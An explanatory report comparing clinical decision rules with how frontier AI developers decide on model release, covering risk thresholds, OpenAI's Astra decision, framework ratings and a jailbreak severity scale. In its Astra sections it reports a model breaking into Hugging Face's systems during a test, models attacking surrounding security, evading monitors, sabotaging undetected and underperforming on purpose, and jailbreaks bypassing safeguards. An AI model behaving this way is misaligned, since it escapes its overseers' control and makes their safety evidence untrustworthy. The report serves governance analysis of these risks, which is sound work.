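# Structured risk scoring and expert judgment in decisions to deploy frontier AI models

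## Deployment decisions, risk scores and clinical decision rules

A deployment decision is an AI developer's choice to release a finished model, release it with restrictions or added safeguards, delay it, or withhold it. For developers' most capable models, experts and executives weigh test results and decide. Some researchers, companies and legislators want more of that decision to be based on scores with fixed limits. Doctors have used such scores, called clinical decision rules, for decades. Medical researchers have studied how to build them, whether they remain accurate for new patients, and whether they improve doctors' decisions. This research offers evidence on the open question of how far scores should guide or replace expert judgment in releasing AI models.

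In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue that the risks of advanced AI to public safety could come largely from a small number of "go/no-go" decisions, such as whether to deploy a particular model. Releasing a model means accepting some risk, which in their example is a 0.01% increase in the chance that someone with bad intentions obtains a biological weapon by following the model's instructions. Holding a model back means losing some of its benefits, since the ability that might help a terrorist develop a toxin might also help a scientist develop a drug. Koessler and colleagues also point out that companies have strong incentives to judge a risk acceptable once they have seen the estimate. Setting a limit in advance prevents this, but it gives companies a reason to produce a lower estimate.

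### Terms for the decision

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models of the day. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a statute reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI laws, instead defines it as a broadly trained, general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. The statute defines deploying a frontier model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, except when the main purpose is to have outsiders test it.

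A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it tests models for severe risks and what it must do in response to the results. By December 2025 twelve companies had published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the AI evaluation organisation METR. The California statute requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to write, publish and comply with such a framework. They must also describe how they review their risk assessments "as part of the decision to deploy". The statute does not specify how much the assessments should count in that decision.

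Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds, levels of model ability that trigger added safeguards. Risk thresholds instead limit the probability and size of harm. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes capability thresholds as more common because developers can measure a model's abilities more easily than they can estimate the resulting harm.

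A structured risk score is a fixed procedure that turns stated inputs into a number or a level, so two people with the same inputs get the same result. In expert judgment, people weigh the evidence without a fixed formula. Structured judgment lies between the two. Experts work through a set list of questions or must argue in a required form, but no formula produces the result. *Systematic review of the effects of care* (Sanders, Rathbone and colleagues, 2017) includes two randomised Canadian trials on sore throats that compared a score directly with structured judgment. In each trial, one group of doctors used a version of the Centor score, which adds up signs of a streptococcal infection, and the other group used a structured checklist.

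### Informing, setting a default, binding

The same score can inform a decision, set a default or bind the decision-makers. If it only informs, they consider it alongside everything else they know and remain free to choose. If it sets a default, they follow its result unless they give reasons for departing from it, which is called an override. If it binds, they must follow the result.

Koessler and colleagues distinguish between informing a decision and determining it, and recommend that AI risk thresholds only inform decisions until risk estimates become more reliable. They also describe arrangements closer to a default, in which crossing a limit could require the company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more tests, without necessarily stopping the release.

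Clinical researchers use similar terms. An assistive rule gives the doctor only a probability, while a directive rule recommends an action. Sanders and colleagues also recorded whether doctors in each trial could ignore the recommendation. They could in the sore-throat trials, but in two Argentine trials of a score for bacterial pneumonia they had to follow it. How accurate a score is and how much authority it should have are therefore separate questions, although requiring doctors to follow a score needs better evidence than giving it to them as extra information.

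### The Ottawa ankle rule

A clinical decision rule combines a few findings about a patient, usually at least three, into a probability or a recommended action. The findings come from the patient's history, a physical examination or test results. Cowley, Farewell and colleagues (2019) note in *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules* that the literature has many names for these tools; "clinical prediction rule" and "risk score" are two common ones.

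The Ottawa ankle rule is among the simplest. Emergency departments used to X-ray most people who came in with a sprained ankle, although fewer than 15% of them had a fracture, according to Bachmann, Kolb and colleagues (2003), in *Accuracy of Ottawa ankle rules to exclude fractures of the ankle*. Canadian researchers developed the rule in 1992, from a study of emergency patients, to cut down on those X-rays. It applies to a patient who has pain around the malleoli, the bony knobs on either side of the ankle, and it recommends an X-ray only if the doctor also finds at least one of the following:

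- tenderness of the bone at the tip of the outer malleolus or along the lowest 6 cm of its back edge
- tenderness in the same places on the inner malleolus
- inability to put weight on the foot both straight after the injury and for four steps in the emergency department

A companion rule for the middle of the foot works the same way, with two other bones to press.

NHS Scotland's *Ottawa Ankle Rules*, a guideline for hospital staff, excludes patients from the rule if they are under 18, pregnant or intoxicated, or have a head injury, several painful injuries or reduced sensation. Some of these exclusions are easy to understand, since a drunk patient or one with a numb leg may not notice the tenderness the doctor is looking for.

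A fixed procedure gives the same recommendation for the same findings, but it still depends on judgment because two doctors may examine the same patient and record different findings. Bachmann and colleagues suspected that differences in clinical skill, in how staff press on the bone and in how openly patients express pain explained part of the variation between studies. A score for AI models would have the same weakness wherever an input depended on someone's interpretation of a test result.

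### Four stages of evidence

Researchers expect a clinical rule to pass through four stages, each of which answers a different question.

Derivation means choosing the inputs and their weights, usually from data on patients whose outcomes are already known. It shows that a combination of findings fits those patients, but this is weak evidence that it will fit others, because a statistical model can fit chance patterns in one data set and then do badly on the next.

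Validation applies the finished rule, unchanged, to patients who played no part in building it, to check whether it is still accurate. Cowley and colleagues cite, for example, a rule for detecting serious bacterial infection in feverish children that did so much worse on new patients that it was useless for care. Narrow validation tests a rule in one similar setting, and broad validation tests it across varied settings.

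An impact study compares care with the rule to care without it, ideally in a randomised trial, to test whether the rule changes decisions or outcomes. An accurate rule can change neither, because doctors may never use it, may apply it wrongly, or may order the scan despite the result.

Implementation means introducing the rule into everyday practice and checking whether doctors keep using it outside a research project. Wallace, Smith and colleagues (2011) warn in *Framework for the impact analysis and implementation of Clinical Prediction Rules (CPRs)* that doctors may fill in the score card diligently at first, then gradually stop using it as they come to feel they know the rule.

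How doctors may reasonably use a clinical decision rule depends on how thoroughly it has been tested. On the scale that Cowley and colleagues adapt from earlier work, doctors should not use a rule in patient care if it has only been derived. They can use a narrowly validated rule cautiously in similar patients, and they can be confident in the predictions of a broadly validated one. Only an impact study supports using the rule to decide on treatment.

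Few clinical decision rules have had their impact on care studied. In one review of 101 rules for children, 17% had narrow validation, 8% had broad validation and none had an impact study. Of 434 rules for primary care, 12 had undergone impact analysis. The Ottawa ankle rule is an exception, with trials of its effect on X-ray orders as well as many validation studies. By the same standard, a risk score for AI models that nobody had tested on new models would have the lowest level of evidence, however sensible its inputs looked.

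### Measuring accuracy

A yes-or-no rule can miss a fracture or send someone for an unnecessary X-ray. Sensitivity is the share of patients with a fracture whom the rule flags, and specificity is the share of patients without one whom it clears. For the ankle, Bachmann and colleagues found a pooled sensitivity of 98.0% and a median specificity of 39.8%. The table applies those figures, rounded, to 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have a fracture.

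| | Fracture | No fracture | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive: rule recommends an X-ray | 98 | 540 | 638 |
| Negative: rule recommends no X-ray | 2 | 360 | 362 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The rule misses 2 fractures and leads to unnecessary X-rays for 540 people. It also spares 362 people an X-ray, which fits the 30–40% reduction that Bachmann and colleagues expected.

Doctors also need to know how likely a fracture is given a patient's result, which predictive values measure. The negative predictive value is the share of negative results that are correct, here 360 of 362, or 99.4%. The positive predictive value is the share of positive results that are correct, here 98 of 638, or 15.4%. Both need to be compared with the baseline rates in these patients, of whom 90% have no fracture and 10% have one. A positive result raises the probability of a fracture only modestly, from 10% to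 15.4%, while a negative result comes close to ruling one out.

Predictive values also depend on the share of patients who have a fracture. If 300 of the 1,000 had one and the rule's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, a positive result would be right 41.2% of the time and a negative one 97.9%. The same arithmetic would apply to a score that flagged dangerous AI models. If few models were dangerous, most of its alarms could be false even with high sensitivity, and estimating how many would require at least a rough idea of how common dangerous models are.

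The figures in the table are also on the favourable side. *Diagnostic accuracy of the Ottawa ankle rule to exclude fractures* (Gomes, Chau and colleagues, 2022) pooled 15 studies of adults and found a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 25%. At those rates, the rule would miss 9 fractures in the same 1,000 patients, and 675 people would have a needless X-ray. Sensitivity across the studies ranged from 59% to 100%. Three studies, one of them in a purely military population, seem to account for the lower average, but the spread illustrates that a rule's accuracy depends partly on where people use it.

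When a score produces a number, someone has to choose a cut-off, and a lower one catches more true cases but raises more false alarms. The designers of the Ottawa rule favoured sensitivity. That made sense when almost everyone was getting an X-ray, because even modest specificity then avoided a great many of them. Bachmann and colleagues observe that doctors want to miss as few fractures as possible, while a health insurer would accept more misses in exchange for fewer X-rays. In a deployment decision, a missed fracture corresponds to releasing a model that contributes to severe harm, and a needless X-ray corresponds to the developer delaying or restricting a harmless model.

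Scores that give probabilities are also judged on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely the predicted probabilities match how often the event happens. If a well-calibrated rule gives a group of cancer patients a 20% chance of residual tumour, about 20 in every 100 of them will have one. Discrimination is how well the score ranks cases in which the event happens above those in which it doesn't. The usual measure is the c-index, which is how often the rule gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

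A score can do well on discrimination and badly on calibration, or the reverse. Halving every probability that a good rule produces leaves the ranking unchanged but makes all the probabilities too low. Cowley and colleagues note that researchers can correct poor calibration afterwards, whereas a rule that cannot tell cases with the outcome from cases without it has little use. Calibration matters a great deal for a risk threshold, because the developer compares the estimated probability with a fixed limit. An estimate that is half the true probability can fall below the limit when the true probability is above it.

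### Differences between the two settings

Ankle injuries and AI releases differ in ways that bear on every one of the four stages:

- Number of cases: Bachmann and colleagues could pool results from 15,581 patients, while frontier developers make only a small number of major release decisions.
- Observable outcomes: an X-ray soon shows whether the patient had a fracture. For frontier AI, the Frontier Model Forum points to a lack of historical data and to the possibility of failures without precedent.
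- Who bears the harm: a missed fracture hurts the patient whom the doctor examined. The California statute is concerned with single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and the victims may never have used the model.
- Adversaries: patients with sore ankles have little reason to fool the rule. Malicious users do have a reason to get around a model's safeguards, and the California statute also provides for incidents in which a model deceives its own developer to subvert controls.
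- Speed of change: ankles are the same as they were in 1992. Frontier models change fast enough that California requires a yearly assessment of whether its legal definition of one needs updating.

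## How AI developers decide on release today

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each test new models against written capability thresholds and add safeguards once a model reaches one. The thresholds describe abilities in words, such as giving a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon, so someone has to judge whether a set of test results amounts to crossing one. Someone also has to judge whether the safeguards are good enough. Fixed rules determine what must follow from each judgment.

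### OpenAI's procedure

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it causes economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model reaches Critical if it opens up a new route to such harm that has no ready precedent.

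The table follows a model through the procedure.

| Step | Who is responsible | Rule or judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Does the framework cover this release? | Safety Advisory Group, in unclear cases | A written list of covered releases, then judgment |
| Run automated tests | OpenAI staff | Rule: every covered model takes them |
| Has the model reached a threshold? | Safety Advisory Group | Judgment, informed by score levels set in advance |
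| Does it need safeguards? | Follows from the step before | Rule: at High, before release; at Critical, during development as well |
| Are the safeguards sufficient? | Safety Advisory Group | Judgment |
| Release the model? | Chief executive or a delegate | Judgment, which the board may reverse |

The automated tests come closest to a structured risk score. Each has an "indicative threshold", a level of performance that OpenAI chose in advance as a sign that the model may have reached the capability threshold. Testers try to bring out everything the model can do by using its most powerful settings, a version that rarely refuses requests, and the best supporting software available. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, because users may later find ways to get more out of the model.

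The results go into a Capabilities Report, which is sent to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The framework does not specify who writes the report. The group can find that the model has reached a threshold, find that it hasn't, or ask for a "deep dive", which might involve outside evaluators, laboratory studies or experts who try to misuse the model. Its finding reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", including how sound the tests were, so the group can clear a model that scores above the indicative threshold or decline to clear one that scores below it.

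Most of OpenAI's capability thresholds would be hard to turn into a number. The High threshold for biology is "meaningful" help to someone with basic technical training in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. The Critical threshold for self-improvement is numerical in part, since a model must cause a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. But OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator, meaning that the acceleration would already have happened by the time anyone could measure it. The earlier warning sign is a "superhuman research-scientist agent", and people would have to decide when a model had become one.

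If a model reaches a threshold, staff prepare a second document, the Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protections against each, the evidence that they work and the risk that remains. Staff are supposed to choose a measure of success and a pass mark for each safeguard. The overall test is whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but OpenAI attaches no probability to that phrase. The Safety Advisory Group also considers what other companies have released. If a competitor releases an equally capable model with weaker protections, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, provided it announces the change, the overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and its safeguards stay stronger than the competitor's.

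OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can do so without the group's participation. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members and chair, normally for a year at a time. A safety committee of the board can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. The group provides expert advice, but it is a weak check on a chief executive who wants to go ahead, because it depends on the chief executive for its membership and cannot block a release.

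In May 2026, OpenAI published a companion document for Californian and European law and described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). The *Financial Times* reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

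Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy pairs each capability threshold with a required standard of safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes two thresholds from version 2.2. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and use, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It reaches the higher one if it can substantially improve the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. As at OpenAI, a rule determines which safeguards follow, but people must judge whether a model's help is significant or the improvement substantial. OpenAI also notes that its two reports, on capabilities and on safeguards, parallel Anthropic's.

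*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve companies' frameworks and found that only Anthropic's described in detail a position like that of an executive risk officer, a senior manager responsible for overseeing risk. This finding applies to version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced with version 3 in February 2026.

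Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Its staff identify the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then define each level as the minimum set of abilities a model would need for that harm to occur. The levels fall into three groups: misuse, machine learning research, and misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

Google DeepMind's first level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons comes close to a risk threshold. A model reaches it if its help to attackers with low to medium resources results in additional "expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is the probability of an event multiplied by the size of the damage. The level's definition gives no figure for either, so two analysts with the same test results could reach different answers.

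Stelling and colleagues gave Google DeepMind's framework 12% for its coverage of governance, which includes who makes decisions and who checks them, compared with 35% for OpenAI's and 49% for Anthropic's. They also noted that Google DeepMind relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary", which leave the company free to act or not.

### Benchmark cut-offs at xAI and Magic

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks used to score models. A company could set a cut-off score and require safeguards for every model above it, which would remove the argument about whether a model's help is "meaningful". In December 2025, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* identified xAI and the coding company Magic as the two developers that relied heavily on quantitative benchmarks; most others did not.

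Neither xAI nor Magic had turned its benchmarks into a complete set of binding limits. xAI said its framework contained thresholds, metrics and procedures that it "may utilize". Stelling and colleagues report that a draft of the framework had included specific capability thresholds, which xAI removed from the final version in August 2025. Grok 4, which xAI had released a month earlier, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests. xAI therefore removed the limits just when they would have applied to a product, although the timing does not establish why. Magic published "illustrative" capability levels and promised to develop detailed tests before deploying frontier coding models.

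Microsoft takes the opposite approach, using qualitative descriptions to sort models into low, medium, high and critical risk. It says these descriptions offer flexibility while the understanding of frontier risks is still developing. This is a reasonable argument against fixing a number too early, but the flexibility also gives a company room to interpret an inconvenient result. A benchmark limits that room only while its scores still separate safer models from more dangerous ones, and in 2026 an OpenAI model scored 100% on one.

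### The Astra decision

OpenAI released that model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September 2026. It was the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches this threshold if it meets either of two conditions:

- it can find previously unknown security flaws and develop working ways to exploit them, in many well-protected critical systems, without human intervention
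- it can devise and carry out new kinds of cyberattack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal

The decision came soon after another unreleased OpenAI model, during a test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the company had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated the model's abilities. OpenAI had directed its monitoring at the work it considered riskiest, so expert judgment had failed at an early step, when the company chose what to monitor.

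#### August: acting before the finding

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments. Acting on "cannot rule out" has the same effect as setting a low cut-off in a clinical rule. OpenAI's framework allows for this because staff are meant to start on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, even before any formal finding.

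OpenAI paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and testing, and said it would ask government agencies and safety organisations to test the model.

OpenAI's framework also required it to halt further development of a model at the Critical threshold until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard. The 2025 text did not specify any, and OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before a model reached that threshold. OpenAI wrote the new security requirements in August 2026 and let each piece of work resume once it met them. Whether OpenAI followed the halt rule depends on two questions that it settled itself: when the rule took effect, since the formal finding came later, and whether the August requirements amounted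 to a Critical standard.

The Hugging Face break-in led to a wider slowdown. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful behaviour) on the latest models intended for release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. The new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.

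One of the new monitoring rules did make pausing the default. When the system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, so nobody has to make the case for a pause. The release procedure has no equivalent deadline or default. OpenAI announced in the same statement that it would revise the Preparedness Framework. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a framework for structured safety arguments as still in preparation.

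#### 1 September: the evidence for the finding

OpenAI announced on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold. The company based this conclusion on expert assessments and on public and private automated benchmarks.

The public benchmark was ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can exploit known security flaws. Astra scored 100%. OpenAI was concerned about contamination, which means that a model may have seen a test's problems or answers during training, so its score partly reflects memory. A perfect score also cannot show how far a model's ability extends beyond the test. In addition, the benchmark covered known flaws, whereas the first Critical condition concerns unknown ones.

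OpenAI then built a newer version of the test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra succeeded much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while producing far less text. It also found and used two previously unreported flaws. The newer material reduces the contamination problem, but there are only 20 cases, so each one moves the score by five percentage points, and all come from a single piece of software.

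In the third part, experts directed Astra at a well-protected browser and operating system. It found unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks. This evidence fits the first condition best, because it involved unknown flaws in real, hardened software. But the condition refers to "many" critical systems, and the published account describes two. Someone had to judge that success on these two, together with the benchmark results, implied success on many others.

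In its announcement, OpenAI published no indicative threshold for either benchmark and presented the Critical rating as the conclusion of the whole investigation rather than the result of any score. The benchmarks did provide a comparison with an earlier model on identical tasks, which expert opinion alone would have lacked. A company that relied only on the public benchmark would have had a perfect score that it could not fully trust.

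#### 3 September: release with restrictions

A Critical rating requires safeguards but does not prohibit release. OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm, and made the model broadly available two days after announcing the rating. It initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers, and planned to give more defenders access through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

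OpenAI supported the decision with several comparisons. When tested with cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. In another test, built after the Hugging Face break-in, models were given extremely hard tasks and could attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour.

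These figures show that the model improved on the previous one, but not that the risk is low enough. With a refusal rate of 91.5%, the model failed to refuse about one request in twelve, although OpenAI has other safeguards, including automated filters and restrictions on risky accounts. The announcement gives neither a minimum acceptable refusal rate nor an estimate of the remaining probability of severe harm.

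Some of the evidence pointed the other way. Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read for signs of trouble. When testers instructed it to evade the monitors, it could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks without detection, and it could deliberately underperform on tests without being caught. Deliberate underperformance matters for any score based on test results, because a low result is weaker evidence of safety if the model can hide its ability. A high result, like Astra's on the cyber benchmarks, is still good evidence of ability. OpenAI stressed that it had mostly seen this behaviour when it told the model to evade monitoring. On 9 September it amended its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports the model's safety tests, to state that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

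The Safety Advisory Group and the chief executive had no formula for weighing a better refusal rate against reasoning that had become harder to monitor. They also had to consider the safeguards' drawbacks. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that OpenAI had warned that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity, and acknowledged that the limits would hold back some people trying to fix security flaws.

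OpenAI's judgments about safeguards may get more outside scrutiny. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would begin independent assessments inside the company of its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring.

### What twelve frameworks commit companies to

The Astra case shows one company using its discretion. Stelling and colleagues examined how much discretion companies keep in general. Most of the team worked at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management. They scored the frameworks of all twelve companies that had published one, using 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether a company states the maximum risk it will accept.

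The researchers gave each criterion one of seven marks, from 0% if the framework did not mention the subject to 100% if it met the highest possible standard. Firm commitments such as "we will" scored higher than discretionary ones such as "we may consider". The researchers weighted the criteria by importance and grouped them into four areas, which counted equally towards the total. The table shows the results for the six developers discussed above.

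| | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Magic | 11% | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
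| Best mark on every criterion | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

The median framework scored 18%. The bottom row combines the highest marks that any company achieved on each criterion. A company that adopted all the practices behind those marks would score 54%, three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, where companies can borrow from other industries. Even the combined framework scores only 39% for risk analysis. A structured risk score would depend most on this area because it includes setting limits and measuring whether a model exceeds them.

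The low scores are partly due to vague wording. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and often left unclear who had the final decision or a veto. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Stelling and colleagues conclude that vague commitments make it hard to predict what a company will do, assess whether its planned response is adequate, or check afterwards whether it kept its word. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but a framework with few firm commitments is harder to violate, and Stelling and colleagues note that the law does not make clear what would count as a violation.

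A low score does not prove that a company handles risk badly, because the researchers assessed only published frameworks. A company with careful internal practices and a short public document would score poorly, while one that broke detailed promises could score well. The researchers cite xAI as an example of poor follow-through because it committed to sharing its results and then released Grok 4 without a model card (a public report on a model and its tests). They also checked only whether a commitment was present, so a company could earn credit for defining a capability threshold that was too high to catch a dangerous model.

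The scoring itself relied on expert judgment. One researcher first scored three of the areas and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed all the marks, and the team revised them until few disagreements remained. This probably made the marks more consistent, but the final figures do not show how far two people working separately would have differed. The one-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is therefore too small to mean much. The 54% figure may also be somewhat inflated, since taking the highest of twelve marks on every criterion tends to select any that the scorers set too high.

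Other choices could change the ranking. G42, an Emirati company, came third with 24%, and the researchers disclose that SaferAI had helped write its framework. They placed Meta just ahead of Google DeepMind, at 21% and 20%, while another rating project, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues say the results differ because they gave credit for explicit commitments in the framework, while other projects also consider safety research and published test results. They published their full reasoning for all 780 marks, so readers who disagree with a mark can find the passage it was based on and rescore it.

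## Scoring by points, as in the proposed scale for jailbreak severity

An additive point score assigns points to each of several findings and adds them up. Many clinical decision rules take this form because a doctor can work out the total at the bedside. The Centor score for sore throats, for example, gives one point each for fever, pus on the tonsils, tender glands at the front of the neck and the absence of a cough. Researchers can then count how many patients with each total have a streptococcal infection, so that a total of 3, for instance, corresponds to a probability of infection.

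The closest counterpart in frontier AI is the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which Anthropic drafted in 2026 with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. It rates jailbreaks from 0 to 4.

The scale rates jailbreaks, not models, but a jailbreak's severity can affect whether a model stays on the market, because developers would not release some models without strong safeguards. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer, to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. A jailbreak that removed all of Fable 5's cyber safeguards would in effect give the public Mythos 5, while a minor jailbreak would not weaken the case for releasing Fable 5. In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how close a newly reported jailbreak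 came to removing all of those safeguards.

### The dispute over Fable 5

Anthropic released both models on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon soon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. On 12 June, after the government learned of Amazon's report, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). According to CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a think tank's analysis of the case, the government had never before used export controls to restrict an AI model.

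Administration officials considered the jailbreak severe. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports them as saying that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model.

Anthropic considered the technique minor. It said on 12 June that the technique had revealed a few simple, known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without any jailbreak. In its later tests, less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the exploit code. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart.

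The government and Anthropic disagreed about more than the jailbreak's severity. A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic had been reckless in its response to the government's concerns. A source close to the company replied that the first call had included no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. According to CNAS, the administration stressed that the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner", while Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and complained that it had received only "verbal evidence". A credible source can report a minor jailbreak, so the partner's credibility does not rebut Anthropic's claim that this one was narrow. On 26 June, two weeks after the order, CNAS still described the severity as contested.

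There was no shared measure to settle the matter. Anthropic wrote afterwards that developers had no agreed standard for deciding which jailbreaks to fix first, and governments had none for deciding when to act.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, an automated filter that blocks risky requests. Anthropic says it stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saying his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. In the quoted statement, Lutnick did not say how severe the jailbreak had been, and the two sides had not publicly agreed on its severity when they agreed on the fix. CyberScoop also quotes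 Christopher Padilla, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, who welcomed the outcome but saw in the episode "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

### Four axes and five levels

Anthropic published its draft scale in early July. Raters score each jailbreak on four axes. Capability gain and breadth describe what an attacker gets from the jailbreak, and ease of weaponisation and discoverability describe how quickly it could become a practical problem.

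| Axis | What raters assess | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | 0: no further than existing tools | 4: expert-level output, or a significant speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | 0: a single vulnerability | Many different targets or techniques |
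| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | 0: months of specialist work, or a trusted finder who keeps it confidential | Full marks: already public, or very easy to find |

Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* that discoverability also has a middle range, for techniques that testers could find with standard effort.

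Capability gain depends on whether the output would help a skilled hacker or only a novice, while ease of weaponisation depends on how skilled someone must be at using language models. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain, because an attacker who has to sort good results from bad ones still needs the expertise the model was supposed to replace.

The rating then takes four steps:

1. Raters score capability gain. If it is zero, they stop and record the jailbreak as CJS-0.
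2. Otherwise they score the other three axes and add up all four scores.
3. They convert the total into an initial level: CJS-0 (none, or informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical).
4. They may raise that level if they judge that it understates the real risk. They may not lower it.

Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Mitchell reports that its examples include a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks, rated CJS-4, and a harmless, tutorial-style demonstration of a common database attack, rated CJS-0.

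Anthropic lists three reasons for raising a jailbreak's severity level, and allows others. The jailbreak may have produced one output that is dangerous enough by itself, such as a critical and hard-to-find flaw in widely used software. The developer may have no quick way to fix the jailbreak. Or the jailbreak may combine with other unresolved ones into something materially worse.

The first three steps produce a structured risk score, and in the fourth, experts can raise the resulting level but not lower it. This suits a developer that worries more about missing a serious jailbreak than about overreacting to a minor one. It also prevents a company under commercial pressure from computing a high level and then using expert judgment to reduce it. The company could still reach a lower level by scoring an axis lower in the first place.

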